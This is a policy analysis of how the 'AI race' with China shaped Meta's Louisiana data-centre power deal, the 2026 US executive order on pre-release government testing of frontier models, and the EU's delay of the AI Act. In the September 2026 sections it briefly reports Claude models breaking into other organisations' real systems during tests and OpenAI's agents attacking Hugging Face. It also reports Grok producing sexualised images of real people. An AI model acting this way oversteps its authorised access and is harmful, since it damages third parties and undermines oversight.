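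Neither Meta nor Laidley, the subsidiary that signed the electricity contract, participated directly in the proceedings, News From The States reported.

The commission also let Entergy skip two normal steps. One was inviting competing offers, which the commission's rules require before a utility builds a plant. Entergy's Larry Hand told the commissioners that a formal tender would have taken another year and that Meta needed "speed to market". As substitute evidence, Entergy pointed out that a sister company had chosen the turbine supplier from three bidders, and that a tender for building the third plant had produced a slightly higher price than Entergy had negotiated for the first two.

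The other missing step was for an administrative law judge to weigh the evidence and make a recommendation to the commissioners. Hand argued that this would waste time, since Entergy would ask the commissioners to approve the settlement whatever the judge recommended. Susan Miller, a lawyer for two groups that opposed the terms, replied that the parties had signed the settlement before the hearing, so the judge could have considered it without delay.

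The Louisiana Public Service Commission's transcript (2025) of the final meeting on 20 August shows many speakers asking for a postponement until October, when they had expected the vote. They worried about bills, water, air pollution and whether local people would get the jobs. Renee Carthan, a single mother, said her electricity bill had more than doubled in two years and she couldn't afford even a dollar more. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan asked the staff's consultant, Lane Sisung, whether waiting would bring any benefit, and Sisung answered, "None whatsoever." The commission's *August 20 2025 Minutes* (2025) record a vote of four to one, with Davante Lewis against.

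The settlement was public except for one attachment, but much of the underlying contract was secret. Groups that joined the case could read the secret parts if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Sisung said publishing those parts would help Meta's competitors. The commission did not approve the contract and kept the right to examine later how Entergy manages it. Entergy must report Meta's electricity use and bills to the commission's staff each year, but the staff may not share the figures, so households in Monroe have to rely on officials to notice if Meta's payments fall short.

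### When the contract ends before the plant is paid off

For the first 15 years, Meta's minimum payments are to cover the full yearly cost of the three plants, including overruns, but Entergy will take 30 years to pay the plants off. Regulators normally let a utility charge its customers for what it has prudently spent, plus a return on the part it has not yet recovered. Under the settlement, the plants count as "system resources for all ELL customers", so if Meta leaves, Entergy can ask its other customers to pay the remaining cost.

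The numbers in this example are illustrative. A utility builds a $3 billion plant, writes it off in equal parts over 30 years, and earns 8 per cent a year on the unpaid balance. A data centre covers the cost for 15 years and then leaves.

| Year | Unpaid at start | Write-off | Return | Cost that year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000m | $100m | $240m | $340m | Data centre |
| 15 | $1,600m | $100m | $128m | $228m | Data centre |
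| 16 | $1,500m | $100m | $120m | $220m | Other customers |
| 30 | $100m | $100m | $8m | $108m | Other customers |

From year 16 to year 30, the other customers pay $1.5 billion in write-offs and $960 million in returns, a total of $2.46 billion. If there are a million of them, each pays $220 in year 16, or about $18 a month. If the utility could sell the plant's electricity to someone else and earned $150 million that year after fuel and running costs, each customer would pay $70 instead.

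Customers could even benefit if the utility needed a new plant by then anyway, because half of this one would already be paid for. Entergy relies on that possibility, and Hand called the half-paid plants "a gift" from Meta that could replace ageing ones in 2041. Entergy's long-term plan already included four new gas plants between 2041 and 2044, so he had grounds to expect a need for them. But nobody knows what gas or solar power will cost in 2041. Sisung conceded that customers might have to pay the remaining cost of plants that were no longer worth running, though he thought this unlikely.

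If the data centre left early, it would owe a termination fee based on the plants' estimated cost. Suppose the plant in the example costs $3.6 billion instead of $3 billion and the data centre leaves after eight years. The unpaid balance is $2.64 billion, a fee based on the estimate covers $2.2 billion, and other customers face the remaining $440 million. Sisung said Entergy had tried and failed to get a fee that rose with the actual cost.

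Other customers also pay from the start for a new 60-mile transmission line, which opponents say costs about $550 million. Hand expected the whole project to change a typical monthly bill by "plus or minus a dollar or so".

### Blue Owl buys in

In October 2025, two months after the vote, Meta announced that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would take 80 per cent of the data centre. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), which Miller filed for the same two groups, describes the deal. A new company, Beignet Investor, which registered in Delaware on the day of the commission's vote, now owns Laidley. Meta rents the building on four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. If Meta leaves and the sale of the data centre doesn't repay the investors, it has to make up the difference.

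Laidley still owes the payments for 15 years, whoever rents the building, and a company that guarantees a subsidiary's debts usually remains bound after selling it, so Earthjustice overstates the problem when it argues that the electricity contract is now "no protection at all". But Laidley was set up to hold only this project, so the contract's protection depends heavily on the guarantee, which is capped. Entergy told the commissioners that it had a legal opinion confirming that the guarantee was enforceable, but Earthjustice says it never filed one. Blue Owl's investors negotiated directly for protection against Meta's departure, while residential customers had no part in writing the contract between Entergy and Meta and depended on the commission to fix it afterwards.

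### Jobs in Louisiana, China in Washington

The first people to speak for the project in August 2025 didn't mention China. Foster Campbell, the commissioner for north Louisiana, talked about parishes "poorer than Appalachia" and young people having to leave to find work. Two development groups spoke about wages, local suppliers and the state's reputation. Entergy's argument was about competition with other states. It said delay might lead Meta to build elsewhere, according to a Citigroup report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center*.

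Speed was still a large part of the argument. In their motion, Entergy and its partners urged the commission to show that it could act "at the new speed of business", because Meta and its industry regard speed as vital to their competitiveness. Competition between companies and between states was enough to shorten the review. Louisiana took such shortcuts without the argument about racing China, which is a problem for critics who blame that argument for them.

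People in Washington invoke China, and Transformer reports that OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster. This argument rests on the serious claim that electricity now limits how much AI a country can run. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it might be unable to plug in. China is far ahead in electricity, so the American lead in chips would be worth much less if companies lacked the power to run them.

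The Action Plan states the problem more strongly, saying that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build, in a passage quoted in White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development*. That is hard to reconcile with how much is being built, or with America's large lead in computing capacity.

Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) rejects the race argument. The environmental group, which wants a national halt to new data centres, calls the race a "convenient lie" that lets companies dismiss any question about water or bills as help for China. It says that Chinese developers care mainly about robots and AI in products, which need less computing power, and that giant data centres exist so that "Silicon Valley can race itself".

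The last point fits Louisiana well. The claim about China is weaker, because some Chinese companies also want to develop artificial general intelligence and would probably build larger data centres if they could get the chips.

Even if electricity supply limits American AI, the country doesn't need to grant every shortcut that a company requests for a project. Gas turbine manufacturers have long waiting lists, so if Entergy had waited a year, another utility might have taken its place in the queue and powered a data centre in Texas or Ohio. The delay would have set Meta back but might have made little difference to the country as a whole. The speakers in Louisiana worried most about who would pay, and a higher termination fee would not have delayed the plants unless Meta had refused to sign.

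### Bills and local opposition in 2026

Opponents of data centres gained a much larger audience as electricity prices rose. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays them rose about ninefold in its 2024 auction, and the market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centres. Customers began paying the higher price in June 2025. Georgia is outside PJM but has also had steep increases in electricity prices, and in November 2025 its voters replaced two Republicans on the state's utility commission with Democrats.

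The White House responded to public anger while continuing to promote construction. In January 2026 it joined several governors in urging PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants under 15-year contracts. In March, Meta and six other companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades needed for their data centres. The pledge is voluntary, so state commissions still have to write the terms into rates and contracts. Like Meta's 15-year contract in Louisiana, the proposed auction contracts would leave open who pays for the plants' remaining years if they last for 30.

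Local governments have more power to stop a project than to improve its electricity contract. Food & Water Watch counted more than $130 billion of proposed data centres that developers lost or cancelled in the first seven months of 2026. The group opposes data centres, so it has an incentive to count generously, and some of those projects may have failed for lack of money or electricity. It also reports that New York adopted a one-year pause on new data centres. Some promoters blamed foreign influence for the opposition. The investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that China was funding it, and according to Food & Water Watch, Fox News had to retract its coverage of the claim.

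Meta has since raised its planned investment in the Louisiana data centre to $50 billion and the site's power to five gigawatts, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Lewis had asked about that figure before the 2025 vote because Mark Zuckerberg had already mentioned it. Entergy now wants seven more gas units, batteries and hundreds of miles of power lines, according to *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026). It again asked to skip competitive bidding, this time under Governor Jeff Landry's fast-track scheme. The Center Square reported that the commission took the first step towards allowing this, with Lewis again casting the only vote against.

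The new plants are harder to justify as future replacements for old ones. Sisung had warned in 2025 that this reasoning would not work as well a second time, because the first three plants would already fill the gap. Arbaje (2026), in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks*, complains that the public still lacks basic information about the data centre. By December a growing number of landowners and environmentalists opposed the expansion, and Lewis said that few people had asked him to vote for it, according to Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*

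On 4 December, shortly before the vote was due, the parties filed a proposed settlement under which Meta would pay another $331 million. *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that $238 million of it would go towards Entergy's Westlake plant. The $331 million comes to about $300 for each of Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, who would otherwise have borne more of the cost.

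## Federal testing of new AI models: the order called off in May 2026

On 21 May 2026, Donald Trump declined to sign an executive order on AI that his officials had negotiated for weeks, citing the American lead over China. The order would have let companies show the government their most capable models before releasing them. On 2 June, he signed a very similar version.

### Mythos and the improvised rules

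In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it only to a small group of organisations, such as banks and large technology companies.

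The government had no settled procedure for a model like Anthropic's Mythos. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tested models that companies chose to submit, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for Mythos alone. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. It did not look as closely at OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

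Officials disagreed about what should replace this arrangement. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to be in charge of the testing.

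### The draft

Most of the draft order told the government to protect its own computer networks, which almost nobody opposed. The disputed part concerned new models, and it had three elements, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*:

- A threshold: the National Security Agency (NSA) would lead a classified process for measuring how good models were at cyber operations, and so decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models".
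- Early access: a developer could ask whether its model qualified, and could give the government access to it up to 90 days before release.
- Trusted partners: selected organisations could also get the model early, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

A developer could decline to take part. The drafters had expected the objection that voluntary review might become a licensing requirement, so they added a clause stating that the section did not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

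### Four days in May

- 19 May: the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, during Trump's recent visit to China, to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 20 May: the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon.
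- 20–21 May: between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke with Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March.
- 21 May: about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to "get in the way of that lead".
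- 22 May: Politico published a leaked draft.

Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order. They had help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to develop faster. Musk denied the reports about his role. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. One official complained that Sacks then called the president "unbeknownst to anybody". Politico reported that Sacks told Trump that voluntary review would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

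Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had just lost an argument inside the White House. The timing of the calls is therefore more certain than their effect.

The companies were divided, and each side's view of the national interest again matched its business interests. Semafor's sources said that OpenAI supported the order, and Kahn reports that Anthropic did too. Both already gave their models to CAISI, so a formal system would have changed less for them than for a company like Meta, which did not. A month later, the White House was still urging Meta to sign a testing agreement, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

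### Was the lead over China the real reason?

A person familiar with the discussions gave Axios a simpler explanation, saying Trump "just hates regulation". The person also called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who fear AI will cause a catastrophe.

The explanation about China depends on what the order would have delayed. If American models are six to nine months ahead and every American company gives the government the full 90 days, customers would get each model up to three months later, which could shrink the lead in publicly available models by a third to a half. But the draft did not stop a company from using its new model to build the next one while officials tested it, so the lead inside the laboratories would hardly change. A company that already spent two months on its own tests could run them during the government's tests and lose only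 one month. Chinese developers who train their systems on the outputs of American models would also have to wait for the new outputs.

A company faced more danger from domestic rivals than from foreign ones. If OpenAI waited 90 days and xAI did not, xAI could win customers in the meantime. That is a good reason for a company to dislike voluntary review, but a mandatory rule would address the problem better than no rule.

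Neither explanation accounts for Trump signing the order on 2 June, twelve days after he rejected it. The lead over China was the same size on both dates, and if he had rejected the order simply because he hated regulation, he would not have signed it. He may have wanted a shorter waiting period, or time to hear last-minute objections. His dislike of regulation could also have made him readier to believe that the order would help China. The public evidence can't separate the two motives. In public, Trump gave the race as his reason, two days after Beijing had announced talks with him on AI.

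### Policy by phone call

Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who teach law at the universities of Texas and Minnesota, were troubled by how Trump reached his decision. Officials from several departments had spent weeks on the wording and briefed the leading companies. A few private conversations then outweighed that work, and nobody had to answer the objections in front of people who disagreed. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the government had no reliable process for working through disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last".

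They also thought the order was about as mild as a serious response could be. Without it, they argued, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case. Large companies might hesitate to use new models whose risks they could not judge. If a model caused a serious cyberattack, a White House under pressure would probably write harsher rules in a hurry.

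Frazier had proposed a similar testing period himself, together with the former White House adviser Dean Ball, so he was defending something close to his own idea. But he and Rozenshtein are open about its drawbacks:

- Delay: 90 days is a real cost, and a laboratory that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't.
- Capacity: CAISI might not have the staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months.
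- Favouritism: officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others, and the public cannot check a classified threshold.
- Precedent: a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one.

Chilson's figure gives an idea of the workload. If companies release two models a month and each review takes 90 days, testers have six models to examine at any time. With 30-day reviews, they have only two, but less time to find problems in each.

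Frazier and Rozenshtein think these drawbacks are worth accepting, but grant that reasonable people can disagree. Their complaint about process is harder to dispute, because it holds even if Sacks was right about the order. An official who knew that Sacks feared a hidden licence could have proposed a shorter period or an expiry date for the programme. The final text suggests that such a compromise was available.

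### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed the order privately. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The commerce secretary was also formally added to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

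The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gives the government a head start of at most 30 days over "other trusted partners", who in turn get the model before the public does. News reports usually described the 30 days as the time before public release, but a developer that follows the whole procedure could take longer than that to reach the public. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the text still includes the clause against mandatory licensing.

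Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The White House said on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and argued that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about the power it gave to one official. He thought the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration was belatedly redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

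If the race argument changed the order, the effect was a twelve-day delay and a shorter voluntary review. The order still gave a government agency more discretion than any company had before it, so it shifted power toward the government rather than to firms. However, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks could make their case to the president by phone in the final hours, an opportunity not open to a hospital or local bank that depended on secure software.

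### A framework kept from the public

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the testing framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the framework could fall short. Major developers might refuse to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The Treasury was also supposed to run a new clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but it had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the next financial year.

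Congress's researchers also mention that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. They were writing within about five weeks of an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The order did not prevent this direct restriction, which is close to the case-by-case control that Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared.

In late July, companies still did not know exactly how the review would work or whether it was truly voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework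 is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its tests, developers could train models to do well on them, and hackers could learn which attacks it feared most. But officials don't need to hide how a company enters the programme, who chooses the trusted partners or how many models the government has examined. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether the order has made anyone safer.

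### September 2026

Public alarm rose quickly in September. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) quotes his warning that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. One of Anthropic's leading safety researchers estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

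Dario Amodei called for slower development that would preserve the American lead. Sam Altman slowed some of OpenAI's work. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Trump answered with the race argument, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." On 13 September he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who described scenarios that would not happen, though he also spoke of putting guardrails in place. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. He too wanted guardrails, but warned that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Chen (2026) reports these remarks in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting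 global governance*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, along with the foreign ministry's reply that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a campaign group that supports AI guardrails. He called the argument about China "a self-serving con", partly because the administration had allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China again. He thought it would not have done so if it really feared a Chinese victory. That does not follow, since Sacks and others sincerely believe that selling chips helps America win. But Hyams is right that many of those who urge speed have money invested in it.

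Talk of an AI race does not reliably distract the public. In September, the president and the Speaker both invoked China, yet journalists, researchers and company staff examined AI safety more closely than before. Some of the best-informed criticism came from inside the companies. This attention did not give outsiders new rights, however. Reporters could ask for the testing framework, for example, but the White House did not have to hand it over.

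### The meeting with Xi

Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit that began on 24 September. Before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Altman, Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the state dinner that evening.

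The governments announced two results on AI:

- A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.
- A communication channel for AI incidents, which Bessent had promoted in the talks before the summit.

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. But the Chinese government's English statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not use Trump's term. Beijing had already announced an agreement to talk in May, and the channel was the more concrete achievement.

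Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Depending on the threshold, Washington might have had to report all four of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in September, or none of them, in which case Beijing would have learned about them from the news. Even a good hotline only provides a warning after something has gone wrong. It can stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't give either country evidence that the other is being careful, and that evidence could give both a reason to slow down.

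As of 17 November, the follow-up talks were still to come and the two governments had not yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made aggressive joint action very difficult. The summit is still evidence against the strongest version of the inevitability argument, because the president, who had refused in May to do anything that might endanger the lead, agreed in September to share warnings with the country he was racing and apparently did not think this would lose the race.

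### A "morally binding" promise

At the end of September, Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, to give the staff who oversee them enough authority, and to let outsiders assess their controls. A committee of each company's board is to review reports on the company's progress.

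The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. He is partly right, because few people outside the companies have the skill or computing power to test a frontier model thoroughly, but that is a better reason to train and pay more government testers than to do without them. Zuckerberg described the commitment as "a start", and Amodei said that everyone had to work together to "win safely".

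The New York Times had just reported a failure of self-policing at OpenAI. According to company emails, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Such warnings usually stay inside a company, and a board committee that receives only managers' reports might never hear of them.

Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress could not agree on any. Johnson said technical progress had made the recommendations of the House's own AI task force obsolete. In December 2026 federal oversight of new frontier models therefore still depended mainly on voluntary arrangements: CAISI's testing agreements, the framework under the June order and the companies' joint commitment. The government could also pressure a particular company, as it had with Anthropic, but no law set out when it would do so.

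The duties that a regulator could enforce came from state laws such as California's, which Trump had tried to discourage. But in May, Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek AI regulation in the states, despite Trump's order against state AI laws. Lawsuits offered another way to examine the companies. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking a California computer-crime law in the Hugging Face incident, and the plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted on their own.

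## The delay of the European Union's AI Act

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general law on AI with duties that regulators can enforce. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to start applying in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, less than a week before most of the duties for "high-risk" systems were due to begin, the EU postponed them. Politicians and companies had argued for two years that Europe was falling behind both the United States and China. The EU also postponed the duties because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

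High-risk systems are those whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. For example, before selling a program in the EU that ranks job applicants, the developer must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, document how it works, test its accuracy, and design it so that a person can overrule it. An employer that uses the program must tell applicants about it and assign trained staff to oversee it.

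### Falling behind two rivals

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* in September 2024. He wrote it at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Draghi wrote that Europe had to concentrate on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China". His race argument is milder than Washington's because he wanted Europe to catch up so that it could pay for pensions, defence and clean energy, and because one of the two rivals, the US, was an ally.

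A year later, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. He asked the Commission to pause the high-risk stage of the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted regulators to judge AI mainly by the risks it had shown in use.

The high-risk duties poorly explain the gap in models. They had not taken effect when companies built those models, and they apply to uses such as hiring, while general-purpose models have separate rules under the Act. Investors may have stayed away because they expected strict rules, but Draghi himself described larger obstacles in his speech, such as industrial electricity at more than twice the American price and a market split between 27 countries.

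His argument is stronger when it concerns the use of AI. Only about 10 per cent of European manufacturers used AI in the year before his speech, and the duties for high-risk systems fall partly on the organisations that buy them. A hospital that can't tell what the law will require of it has a reason to put off buying one.

### Requests from European and American companies

Large American technology companies did most of the early lobbying against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. In February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked the EU for "excessive" regulation. Then, in July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The companies included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer. They warned that the rules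 threatened every industry's ability to use AI "at the scale required by global competition", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).

*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the CEOs wanted to pause both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a month later, and the EU has not postponed them since. The EU therefore kept its rules for the models at the centre of the race and delayed those for hiring software and credit scoring, which have little to do with who builds the most capable AI.

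### The missing standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying how a developer should measure it. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into detailed specifications, and regulators would presume that a company following them complied with the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the work fell far behind schedule. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

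The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, gives these two problems as the reasons for the new dates. It does not mention foreign competition in explaining the delay, and people with no interest in a race could accept those reasons. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes both trade unions and employers, supported tying the duties to the arrival of the standards.

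Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and twelve months for AI in regulated products, after the Commission confirmed that the standards or similar tools were available. Even without standards, the duties would have started by 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, made those deadlines the fixed start dates.

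Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but compared with the Commission's proposal they can only lengthen the delay. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 September 2026, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 March 2027 under its proposal. Under the final law they begin nine months later, in December 2027. The EU needed a delay because the standards were late, but that is no reason to wait until December 2027 if they are ready sooner.

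CCIA Europe, the European arm of the lobby group that fought the American antitrust bills of 2021, had asked for exactly these fixed dates. This does not prove that its request led to them, since the dates were already in the proposal and the Council and the Parliament had their own reason to want certainty.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital rules.

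| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position | |
| 26 March | The Parliament adopts its position | 569 for, 45 against, 23 abstentions |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | |
| 16 June | The Parliament approves the deal | 423 for, 57 against, 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it | |
| 27 July | The law enters into force | |

The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares the options for a law and estimates their effects. It argued that its amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. But Niestadt (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when it has a choice between options. The Parliament and the Council soon chose different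 options on several points, so there had been options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* likewise objects that the package made substantive changes without properly assessing their impact.

According to Niestadt, a shorter staff document estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that would come from dropping a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use. The delay itself would save between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is about half of one per cent of what Meta plans to invest in its Louisiana data centre, so lower paperwork costs will do little to close the gap with the United States. The estimate leaves out products that companies might otherwise have withheld from Europe, which could matter more.

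The Commission asked for evidence on the whole digital package from 16 September to 14 October 2025, received 513 responses, and published the proposal five weeks later. It had also received 718 responses to three related consultations in the spring, and 106 small firms answered a separate survey. Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief". Business representatives asked for a later start to the high-risk duties, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for one. Small firms mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance, and were less interested in changing the law.

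### What the Parliament and the Council changed

Civil society groups objected most sharply to the Commission's plan to abolish a registration requirement. Under the original Act, a developer may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area, for instance because it only sorts application forms by date. The developer must then register the system in a public EU database. Without this step, outsiders would have had no easy way to learn that a company had exempted itself. The EU's data protection authorities and the European doctors' association also objected, and the final law keeps a simplified form of registration.

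Legislators also restored part of the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. However, legislators exempted AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the rules for machines.

The largest addition was a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been barred from selling "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The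 ban also covers a general image generator if people can predictably make it produce such material and its developer has not taken reasonable precautions. It applies to anyone who uses an AI system to make such material in their work, but the Act leaves purely private use to other laws.

The ban went from the Council's position to full effect in less than nine months. Legislators worried about Europe's competitiveness were still willing to put a new restriction on AI companies when the harm was obvious.

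Other objections failed. The consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay itself, and more than a hundred groups had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act.

### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. Six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, she found that it had mishandled other proposals it considered urgent. Critics of the AI delay can easily misuse this finding, because one of those proposals has a similar name. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) covers three subjects:

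- Omnibus I, on companies' duties to check for harm to people and the environment in their business
- measures against migrant smuggling
- changes to the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm support

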